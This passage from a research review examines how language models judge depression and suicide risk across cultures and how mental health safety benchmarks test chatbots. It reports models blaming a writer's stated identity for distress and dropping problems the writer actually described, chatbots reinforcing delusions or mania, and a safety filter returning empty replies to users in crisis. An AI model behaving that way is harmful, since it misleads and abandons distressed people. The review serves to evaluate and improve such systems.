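| Depressed mood | 59% | 60% |
| Loss of interest | 39% | 27% |
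| Anger and irritability | 22% | 41% |
| Sleep disturbance (bodily) | 15% | 20% |
| Suicidal ideas | 0% | 6% |

Sakai and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages models from choosing suicidal ideas. If so, a model that simulates patients would leave out the symptom that matters most in an emergency.

Prompts in the local language had mixed effects. The difference between the two groups moved towards the clinical pattern in 15 of the 30 settings, the number expected by chance. DeepSeek improved in every setting, the only statistically significant change for any model, while GPT-4o got worse in every setting. The prompts about Westerners stayed in English, so these comparisons changed both language and nationality. The symptoms chosen for the two groups became less alike in 28 settings, but often not in the way expected from clinical studies.

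A model can also rank symptoms the same way for every country even if it has accurate information about each one. Suppose 70% of depressed people in China and 60% in Canada are tired, and tiredness is the most common symptom in both countries. A model that always named the most common symptom would correctly answer "tiredness" for both, but its answers wouldn't show the difference in rates. Sakai and colleagues partly addressed this with a second task, in which the model saw one symptom and chose which of two nationalities was more likely to express it. The models often favoured the same group for every type of symptom, so they did poorly even when asked for a comparison.

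### Should a model reproduce a group's pattern?

The clinical difference between Chinese and Western patients is an uncertain target because it depends on how clinicians ask about symptoms. Some of the study's more detailed targets are also hard to reconcile. To match Parker's study, a model had to choose depressed mood more often for Australians than for Chinese people, but to match the study by Dere and colleagues, it had to choose it less often for Canadians than for Chinese people. The finding by Dere and colleagues held only relative to patients' total psychological symptoms, which were lower among the Chinese patients. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that the East–West difference may vary with the situation and that a DSM list may miss how people outside the West experience depression.

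A well-established cultural pattern can still mislead a model about an individual. Sakai and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that knows a user's country might do better to emphasise bodily symptoms for people from Eastern countries and psychological ones for people from Western countries. But in Parker's study, 40% of the Malaysian Chinese patients did not name a bodily symptom as their main complaint. If a model gave less weight to what those patients said about their mood, it would underrate their distress. The pattern is a good reason to ask a Chinese patient about sleep and pain as well as sadness, but not to discount any of the answers.

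Matching group patterns makes more sense when a model simulates a whole population, for example to produce test data. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) tested four inexpensive models on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about self-harm. The models answered as Americans with 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status, and Keough instructed them to reflect how common symptoms are in each group. Their scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high, out of 24, for every group that Keough could compare with a national health survey.

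The models also distorted the differences between groups. Low-income personas scored about 4.8 points higher than high-income ones, compared with a gap of 2.0 in the survey. The gaps differ partly because the low-income personas mentioned Medicaid, the American health insurance for people with low incomes. When the comparison uses survey respondents on Medicaid, the survey gap is 3.3. Black respondents in the survey scored slightly higher than White ones, but two models shrank this gap and the other two flattened or reversed it.

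The survey data came from 2005 to 2018, and depression has since become more common in the United States. The excess was about a point smaller in each group when measured against data from 2021 to 2023, but it did not disappear. A clinician who read the simulated cases one at a time would probably not have noticed the problem, because only 2.7% of those with elevated scores broke the diagnostic rule that a depressed person must have low mood or loss of interest.

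Xu and Abdullah created their multilingual patients by taking 12 English profiles and changing only the nationality and the language. All the judges read the same interviews. Among the Bengali patients, GPT-4o-mini identified the more depressed patient in 92% of pairs, while an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 63% of the pairs it did not call a tie. GPT-4o-mini's result suggests that the interviews largely preserved the order of severity, so the smaller model probably had trouble reading Bengali.

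Such patients may still be unrealistic. The rest of each profile, including the symptoms and life history, was unchanged from the English version. The interviews, like translated posts, may therefore contain few local idioms.

### National suicide rates and individual risk

In an early study, *Can large language models be sensitive to culture suicide risk assessment?*, Levkovich, Shinan-Altman and Elyoseph (2024) tested how nationality affects AI models' assessments of suicide risk. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 descriptions of people from Greece, where suicide is relatively rare, and South Korea, where it is common. South Korea had 24.1 suicides per 100,000 people in 2020, the highest rate in the OECD, according to *Hwa-byung (anger syndrome) as a risk factor for suicidal ideation* (Kwon, 2024).

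The models rated each character's chance of having suicidal thoughts, attempting suicide, making a severe attempt and dying. GPT-4 rated only the chances of a severe attempt and of dying higher for the South Korean characters. It also rated men higher than women on all four measures, which GPT-3.5 did not.

Levkovich and colleagues see GPT-4's higher ratings for the Korean characters as sensitivity to culture, but the model might have been drawing on national statistics. The characters are fictional, so no later outcome can show whether the higher ratings were more accurate. A national suicide rate covers the whole population, most of whom are not in crisis, so it does not measure how often Koreans and Greeks in the same crisis die by suicide. If a service used one cut-off for these ratings, a Greek person would have to be in greater danger than a Korean person to get the same response.

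A person's culture is more useful as a reason to ask how they view suicide. *Cultural Considerations in Suicide Risk Assessment with Immigrant and Refugee Populations* stresses the patient's own view of suicide, as shaped by their background, and notes that how acceptable suicide is in a person's religion is a strong predictor. Two people from South Korea can hold opposite views, so a model would have to ask each person for theirs.

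### One added sentence about identity

People often mention their identity without saying that it explains their distress. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to such mentions. They used 654 Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts, 153 about distress without suicidal content, and 500 social media posts about self-harm. None of the posts mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexual orientation, gender identity, disability or immigration status.

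The researchers added one sentence to the start of each post, such as "I'm an immigrant", and left the rest unchanged. They used nine marginalised identities (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled and immigrant), four majority ones (straight, cisgender, White and Christian) and two roles (student and teacher). They also kept a version with no added sentence. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.5 9B and GPT-4o-mini, replied to all 16 versions of every post.

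Adding an identity had little effect on basic safety. Within each model, recognition of suicide risk and referral to crisis services differed by less than 2 percentage points between marginalised and majority identities. Differences between models were far larger. Phi-4-mini recognised the risk in about 50% of its replies, and Gemini in 96% to 98%. No model refused marginalised writers more often than majority writers.

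These results fit those of *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), in which the race and gender of fictional patients did not affect the stigma in models' answers. But Goel and colleagues recorded only whether a reply recognised the risk, not how high the model rated it. If a model recognises nearly every case, this yes-or-no measure can show little difference between groups, even though the model could still rate one writer's risk as moderate and another's as high.

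The explanation of the distress did change. The table shows how often two of the models suggested that the writer's identity was a cause, although the post had not said so.

| Identity stated | Gemini, suicidal posts | Gemini, self-harm posts | Qwen, suicidal posts | Qwen, self-harm posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, average | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Marginalised, average | 4.6% | 8.7% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
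| Immigrant | 14% | 34% | 11% | 20% |

Three other models showed a gap of 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the same direction, and Phi-4-mini almost never made such a claim. The pattern was stronger in the Reddit posts without suicidal content. Across all models, replies to those posts blamed a marginalised identity 5.8% of the time and a majority identity 0.3% of the time.

Some replies replaced problems the writer had described with ones related to the writer's stated identity. One person had written about recent surgery, rent and a relationship. When the post began "I'm White", the model's summary included money worries, but when it began "I'm an immigrant", the summary listed immigration status instead. Another writer feared her husband's reaction to her suicidal feelings. When her post began "I'm bisexual", the model described her as ashamed of her bisexuality instead. A reviewer or another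 program that relied on the "immigrant" summary would not learn about the rent.

A model could reasonably infer that an identity is relevant when someone opens with it, but the models made that inference about students and teachers at most 1.4% of the time, even though study and work are common sources of stress. The design shows only that the post gave no evidence for an explanation. The explanation may still be right, since discrimination does contribute to distress. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, classified the replies, and one of the researchers checked 50 of its labels on attribution and agreed with 49.

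Immigrants were the most likely to be told that their identity had caused their distress, but fewer than 3% of the replies to them mentioned a service for immigrants. By comparison, 15% to 28% of replies to LGBTQ+ writers mentioned a service for their community, such as the Trevor Project. A model can use a person's identity to suggest a suitable service without making any claim about why they are suffering.

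A longer prompt, written with a clinician, told the models how to respond at three levels of concern and nearly eliminated the unsupported explanations. The share of replies that blamed a marginalised identity fell to 0.3% for the Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts and 0.8% for the self-harm posts. Referrals to crisis services rose to between 93% and 100%. The models also mentioned identity less in general, which might make their replies worse for someone whose distress did come from discrimination.

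### Feeling understood and being understood

People may welcome a reply that takes their culture into account. In *Cultural Prompting Improves the Empathy and Cultural Responsiveness of GPT-Generated Therapy Responses*, Xie, Zhai and colleagues (2025) worked with community partners who wrote messages in Chinese from the point of view of Chinese American family caregivers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 replied to 45 of these messages, with and without an instruction to fully consider the caregiver's Chinese cultural background. Thirty-six participants rated the replies without knowing which model or prompt had produced them.

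| Rating | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, cultural prompt | DeepSeek-V3, plain | DeepSeek-V3, cultural prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural competence (1–7) | 4.01 | 5.00 | 4.08 | 4.26 |
| Cultural relevance (1–5) | 2.96 | 3.63 | 2.98 | 3.22 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.52 | 3.94 | 3.39 | 3.41 |

All three improvements were statistically significant for GPT-4o but none were for DeepSeek-V3, perhaps because the researchers had developed the rest of the prompt on GPT models. Nineteen of the 36 participants chose GPT-4o with the cultural prompt as their favorite, and 15 chose GPT-4o without it as their least favorite. Most of the participants were well-educated women who had lived in the United States for many years. The researchers also left out messages with little cultural content, such as "I am too stressed", so the benefit may be smaller in everyday use.

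The trial measured how the replies came across but did not check whether the models had judged the caregivers' distress correctly. In one example, a caregiver faced a difficult decision about their mother. The plain reply called uncertainty normal and asked what concerned the caregiver most. The culturally prompted reply told the caregiver that their sense of duty and filial piety was clear. Many Chinese American caregivers would feel understood, but one who was exhausted and resentful might find it harder to admit those feelings after the praise.

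Ratings of empathy may therefore reward the kind of assumption that Goel and colleagues count as a fault. As they note, common measures of empathy give credit for interpreting a person's experience. A developer who tuned a model on such ratings could make it more confident about what a Chinese or Black user must be feeling.

### When context helps, and when to ask

Information about culture is most likely to help when it clarifies something the person has said, such as by showing that a phrase is an idiom or explaining why a failed exam feels like a disgrace. It is most likely to do harm when nothing in the message needs explaining, because the model can then only add what is typical of the group.

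Direct evidence about severity ratings is mixed. In the study by Aquilina and colleagues, community information and examples led models to overrate severity in fewer posts but underrate it in more. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, naming China raised ChatGPT-4o's depression rating only slightly. Neither result shows whether the models understood a writer better.

Asking the person what they mean makes a model's assumptions about their group less important. In the earlier example, a model that used a base rate of 5% put the probability of depression at 34%, and one that used 10% put it at 53%. If both models ask the writer what they meant and get an answer that is 20 times as likely from a depressed person as from anyone else, the probabilities rise to 91% and 96%, and the gap between them shrinks from about 18 percentage points to about 4. If the answer is instead 20 times as likely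 from someone who isn't depressed, the probabilities fall to 3% and 5%.

Asking also lets people decide what their identity has to do with their distress, as the CFI does. Goel and colleagues distinguish between acknowledging an identity, exploring whether it is relevant, and asserting that it is a cause. If someone writes "I'm an immigrant" and then a paragraph about rent, a model could ask about the rent and then ask whether anything about the person's situation makes it harder to get help.

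People may not answer a chatbot's questions, or may leave if it asks too much, and it still has to ask about immediate danger first. Goel and colleagues tested only single replies, as did Xie and colleagues, so it is unclear how well models use the answers they get, or whether they drop a wrong assumption once the person corrects it.

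## What do current safety evaluations test, and what would a cross-cultural evaluation require?

Safety evaluations usually test how a chatbot replies to someone in crisis. They can show whether it asks about danger, offers help or says something harmful. They show much less about whether it responds at the same level of distress for an American as for a Nepali.

### DistressBench

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. The researchers work for Scale AI, which evaluates models. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. Each conversation has about ten criteria for a good final reply, weighted by importance. A language model drafted most of the criteria, and the clinicians reworded 88.5% of those drafts and added others. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the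 median model 71.4%.

Models were better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it. Of the replies that met every criterion for recognising the distress, 35.3% missed at least one required step towards help. Many of these incomplete cases still included a referral. In 77% of the 200 that the researchers examined, the model had named a crisis line or emergency service at some point. In 12.5% it had suggested human help earlier but not in the final reply, the only one scored. In 5.5% it never suggested human help.

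To check the automated scoring, three clinicians judged replies to 75 of the conversations. They agreed least about whether a reply had recognised the distress (75.1% of judgments, compared with 89.5% for referrals to help). Rein and colleagues attribute this to an unclear standard, because some clinicians may have wanted the reply to name the distress while others accepted a reply that simply acted on it. Raters in different countries could apply different standards, since a reply that responds to the distress without naming it may be better where psychiatric terms carry a heavy stigma.

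The models scored almost the same on conversations with under-18s (70.7%) as on those with adults (71.0%). The paper calls this invariance across age, but it is not measurement invariance, because the two sets contain different conversations and criteria. If one set were easier, similar averages could hide a bias. Comparing average scores on unrelated English and Hindi conversations would have the same problem.

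The benchmark includes 38 conversations about cultural or spiritual crises, but these are also in English. Its referral criteria are based on American services, such as the 988 crisis line, and Rein and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence of safety elsewhere.

The study also found a problem with a safety filter. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% for conversations with an escalating pattern, but only 0.8% for those about planning a suicide. Although the study did not test this, a filter that reacts to agitation could leave more people without a reply in communities where distress is often loud, as in an *ataque de nervios*.

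### The validation of VERA-MH

VERA-MH is an open-source evaluation of how chatbots handle suicide risk. Its developers at Spring Health, an American mental health company, checked its automated scoring against clinicians' ratings. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports on 90 conversations in which models played both the user and the chatbot. Six of the company's clinicians rated the chatbots on five dimensions, including whether they detected possible risk, asked about it and guided the user to human care.

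| | DistressBench | VERA-MH validation |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | Written by clinicians | Generated by models |
| Clinicians who checked the scoring | 3, on 75 conversations | 6, with 3 for each of 90 conversations |
| Agreement among clinicians | 0.64 (kappa) | 0.77 (alpha) |
| Automated judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority | 0.82 (kappa) | 0.81 (alpha) |
| Breakdowns reported | Age, intent and stage of crisis | Chatbot, risk level, openness and realism |

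These figures show that clinicians can apply a shared rubric fairly consistently and that a model can imitate them, but the clinicians may all miss the same things.

The automated judge found that the chatbot failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe in half of the 90 conversations. Two of the three chatbots, GPT-4o and GPT-5, are now old, but the result shows that an evaluation can measure whether a chatbot checks for these risks.

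The simulated users were less convincing. The designers specified how openly each one should disclose suicidal thoughts, but clinicians perceived the intended level of openness only 36.5% of the time. Clinicians disagreed with the intended level of risk in 59 cases, and in 53 of them they saw less risk than intended. Simulating someone who hints at distress in the way a particular community does would probably be even harder for a model.

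The ten user profiles varied in race and ethnicity, but Bentley and colleagues did not break down agreement by either. Any such comparison would have relied on a few fictional users.

### What developers publish

Some newer evaluations cover more languages. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that more than 80 licensed experts helped to build and that covers everyday problems as well as emergencies. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automated news brief, reports that the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and that the experts came from 22 countries.

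That is an average of 64 conversations per language and about four experts per country. If a model handled 80% of 64 conversations well, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 percentage points for one language and about 14 for the difference between two. A test of this size can reveal a language where the model fails badly, but it could easily miss a modest threshold shift.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also shared anonymised information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. Transluce, an independent research organisation, used this information to make 157 simulated users more realistic for an evaluation published in August 2026. The evaluation tested 77 model variants in more than 50,000 conversations and measured 14 behaviours, which more than 30 clinical experts helped to define and validate. The organisations Transluce names among these experts are all American.

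Transluce found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newer models still sometimes struggled with ambiguous situations, such as a request for fiction that may be about the user's own suicide. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported a similar result from the company Mpathic, whose tests of six models found weaknesses when risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. A model may miss even a plain statement of distress if it cannot interpret the local idiom, so good results on obvious crises may not carry over to another culture.

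### What a worldwide prevalence figure assumes

OpenAI has also estimated how many users are at risk. Bentley and colleagues cite its figure of roughly 1.2 million people a week who indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. Any estimate of this kind depends on how a company detects such conversations:

flagged users = (users who state a plan × share caught) + (other users × false-alarm rate)

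Suppose a detector monitors a million users in each of two languages, and 1,500 users of each language state a plan. The table shows what the company would count, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Language | Share caught | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.02% | 1,200 | 200 | 1,400 |
| B | 40% | 0.02% | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| B, if the detector also misreads common idioms | 40% | 0.1% | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 |

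In the second row, speakers of language B appear to be at much lower risk than speakers of language A. In the third row, they appear to be at higher risk, although the detector still misses 900 of the 1,500. Adding up the flags from all languages gives a meaningful worldwide total only if misses and false alarms roughly cancel out. Comparisons between languages are meaningful only if the detector makes errors at similar rates in each.

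Reviewers can find false alarms by reading the flagged conversations, but missed cases are much harder to find. In the second row, about one in every 1,100 unflagged users has stated a plan, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would contain only about nine. Even a perfect detector would count only people who disclose a plan.

### A proposal: start with the decision

Evaluators could combine existing methods into a fuller evaluation. For example, a company that uses a model in the United States to decide which users should get a call from a counsellor might want to offer the service in Nepali.

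The company first has to define who needs a call, which might be anyone with at least moderate depression or any current thoughts of suicide. Depression and suicidal thoughts are separate constructs, so it should test for each separately. It should also score the model's judgment separately from its reply, since DistressBench shows that a model can recognise a crisis and still respond incompletely. The test should cover the whole product, including any filter that might block a message before the model answers.

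Next, researchers work with local clinicians and community members to collect expressions of distress. The studies in Mali and Sierra Leone used 30 and 75 interviews, which is a rough guide to how many are needed. Interviewers should ask what people say when they are mildly troubled, severely distressed or suicidal, and what they would leave unsaid. Researchers also need ordinary expressions from people who are well.

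### Three kinds of test item

No single kind of text can separate the effects of language, idiom and severity, so the company needs three.

| Kind of item | What stays the same | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that people wrote in their own language | Nothing, so researchers have to measure each writer's severity | Whether equally distressed Americans and Nepalis get the same score |
| Translations in both directions | The message | Whether language or translation changes the score |
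| Anchor cases in local wording | The severity, as confirmed by local clinicians and readers | Whether the model has a different threshold in Nepali |

The native texts are the most important and the hardest to obtain. Some already exist in other languages. For example, *CRADLE Bench* (2025) mentions a dataset of Chinese hotline transcripts labeled for mood, suicidal thoughts and planning. The company could try out its procedure with simulated users, but the VERA-MH results are a reason not to rely on simulated users for indirect disclosure.

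Developers should not see all the items. If they train a model on the test's idioms, it may pass without understanding any others. Scale AI keeps half of DistressBench's conversations private for a similar reason.

### Collecting more than one label

Each writer of a native text would complete a locally validated PHQ-9 and have a diagnostic interview with a clinician who has not seen the questionnaire results or the model's score. Other clinicians and community readers would then judge a subset of the texts.

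| Task | Suggested number | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts for raters to judge | About 200 per community | Aquilina and colleagues used 1,198 posts from six forums |
| Community readers per text | At least 4 insiders and 4 outsiders | Aquilina and colleagues |
| Clinicians per text | 3 | Rein and colleagues; Bentley and colleagues |

If three clinicians rate each text, 200 texts require 600 ratings. VERA-MH clinicians rated an average of 45 conversations each, and at that rate the company would need about 13 Nepali-speaking clinicians. *CounselBench*, a benchmark of answers to mental health questions, used 100 professionals for 2,000 expert evaluations, or 20 each. At that rate, the company would need 30 clinicians.

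Raters should judge a whole message or conversation. When the DistressBench clinicians rated the safety of each turn, their agreement was barely above chance (kappa about 0.03), and the researchers discarded the ratings.

The company also has to be careful when it compares kappa between countries, because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which depends on how common each answer is. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of texts in both countries. If they each see distress in half of the American texts, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80. If they each see it in only 10% of the Nepali texts, chance agreement is 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The Nepali raters would seem much less reliable although they agree just as often. The company can avoid this mistake by reporting raw agreement and the share of texts rated as showing distress alongside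 kappa.

### Setting tolerances and sample sizes

With these data, analysts can estimate the model's loading and intercept in each language, and use the raters and anchor cases to check for threshold shifts. The model will never score two groups identically, so before seeing the results, the company should decide how large a difference it can accept by estimating how many people an error would affect.

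Suppose PHQ-9 severity has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and everyone at least one standard deviation above average needs a call. If severity follows a bell curve, that is 159 of every 1,000 people. If a model's Nepali scores were all one point too low but otherwise perfect, it would flag 120 of those 159 people and miss 39, about a quarter. To miss no more than a tenth, the company would have to keep this error below about 0.4 points.

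This tolerance determines how many people the study needs. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, which matches a typical miss of about 4 points, the 95% margin of error for a difference in average error between two groups of n people is:

margin = 1.96 × 5 × √(2/n)

| People per group | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 points |
| 400 | 0.7 points |
| 1,200 | 0.4 points |

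The Chinese and German PHQ-9 study had a little over 400 people in each group. A study of that size would usually detect a one-point shift, but it could not establish that the shift was under 0.4 points. A study with 100 people per group would miss a one-point shift about 70% of the time. Before launching, the company should therefore require the whole confidence interval for the shift to lie within its tolerance, rather than rely on a finding of "no significant difference."

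The tolerance can differ by direction. The company might accept Nepali scores that are a point too high but not a point too low, because an unnecessary call does little harm.

Measuring missed cases requires a separate sample size calculation. If the model catches about 80% of people who need help, the company needs about 120 such people in each language to estimate how much that share differs between languages, to within 10 percentage points. In the Nepali validation study, 17 of 125 primary care patients were depressed, so finding 120 depressed people in similar clinics would mean interviewing almost 900 patients. People with suicidal plans would be rarer still. Recruiting through psychiatric clinics would be quicker, but it would leave out people who never seek care.

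### Investigating failures and repeating the test

If the model fails, the scores alone may not explain why. With consent, interviewers could use the Cultural Formulation Interview (CFI) to ask writers what they meant in the messages where the model disagreed most with the labels. Interviewers should also talk to some randomly chosen writers whose messages were mild according to the model and every label. If several of these writers turn out to be severely distressed, the labels are missing some of the same distress as the model.

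The answers help the company decide whether to adjust the cut-off, improve the model or replace a faulty questionnaire.

The company should repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or its filters change, because results can differ between versions. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, returned an empty final reply in 1.7% of DistressBench attempts, compared with 7.5% for Claude Fable 5. Transluce reuses the same simulated users to compare versions. Repeating the Nepali test would take little work because the texts and labels stay the same and only the model's scores need collecting again. The company would need new texts when the service reaches new groups or when people's ways of expressing distress change.

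### Consent, privacy, cost and small populations

Van der Boor and van der Boor point out that people in humanitarian crises depend on those who provide assistance, which limits their ability to give meaningful consent. Someone unconnected with the aid should therefore invite them to take part, and refusing should not affect the aid they receive. Researchers who collect messages about suicide also need a clinician ready to respond if a participant is in danger.

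Protecting writers' privacy makes it harder to test a model on realistic messages. In a small community, an unusual phrase or family event can identify the writer even without a name. Paraphrasing the message protects the writer but may remove the idiom that the researchers want to test. They could keep the original texts on a secure system, run the model there and publish only the results, but that would make the work harder for outsiders to check.

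Cost also varies by language. Many companies charge by the token, a small unit of text that models process. In an analysis that van der Boor and van der Boor cite, the same content took about 87% more tokens in Dutch than in English and 151% more in Polish. Running the same test in Polish would therefore cost about two and a half times as much as in English. For most evaluations, though, the clinicians' time would probably be the largest expense.

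Some language communities are too small to provide 1,200 participants, or even 120 people at high risk. Pooling them with larger neighbours would make the average more precise, but it could hide the difference the test is meant to find. Interviews, anchor cases and repeated checks by community readers can still reveal serious errors in a small group, but they cannot show that a threshold shift is within a narrow tolerance. A company in this position should publish the wide margin of error and have people who know the language review conversations, including some the model did not flag.

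People are already using these tools without such tests. In a survey cited by van der Boor and van der Boor, 70% of aid workers used AI every week, while fewer than a quarter of their organisations had a formal AI strategy. IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* notes that regulation and local evidence can be limited in low- and middle-income countries. Where a full study would take years, it would be practical to start with the anchor cases and translated messages. A small team of local clinicians and readers could prepare them and find the worst errors before many people rely on the model.
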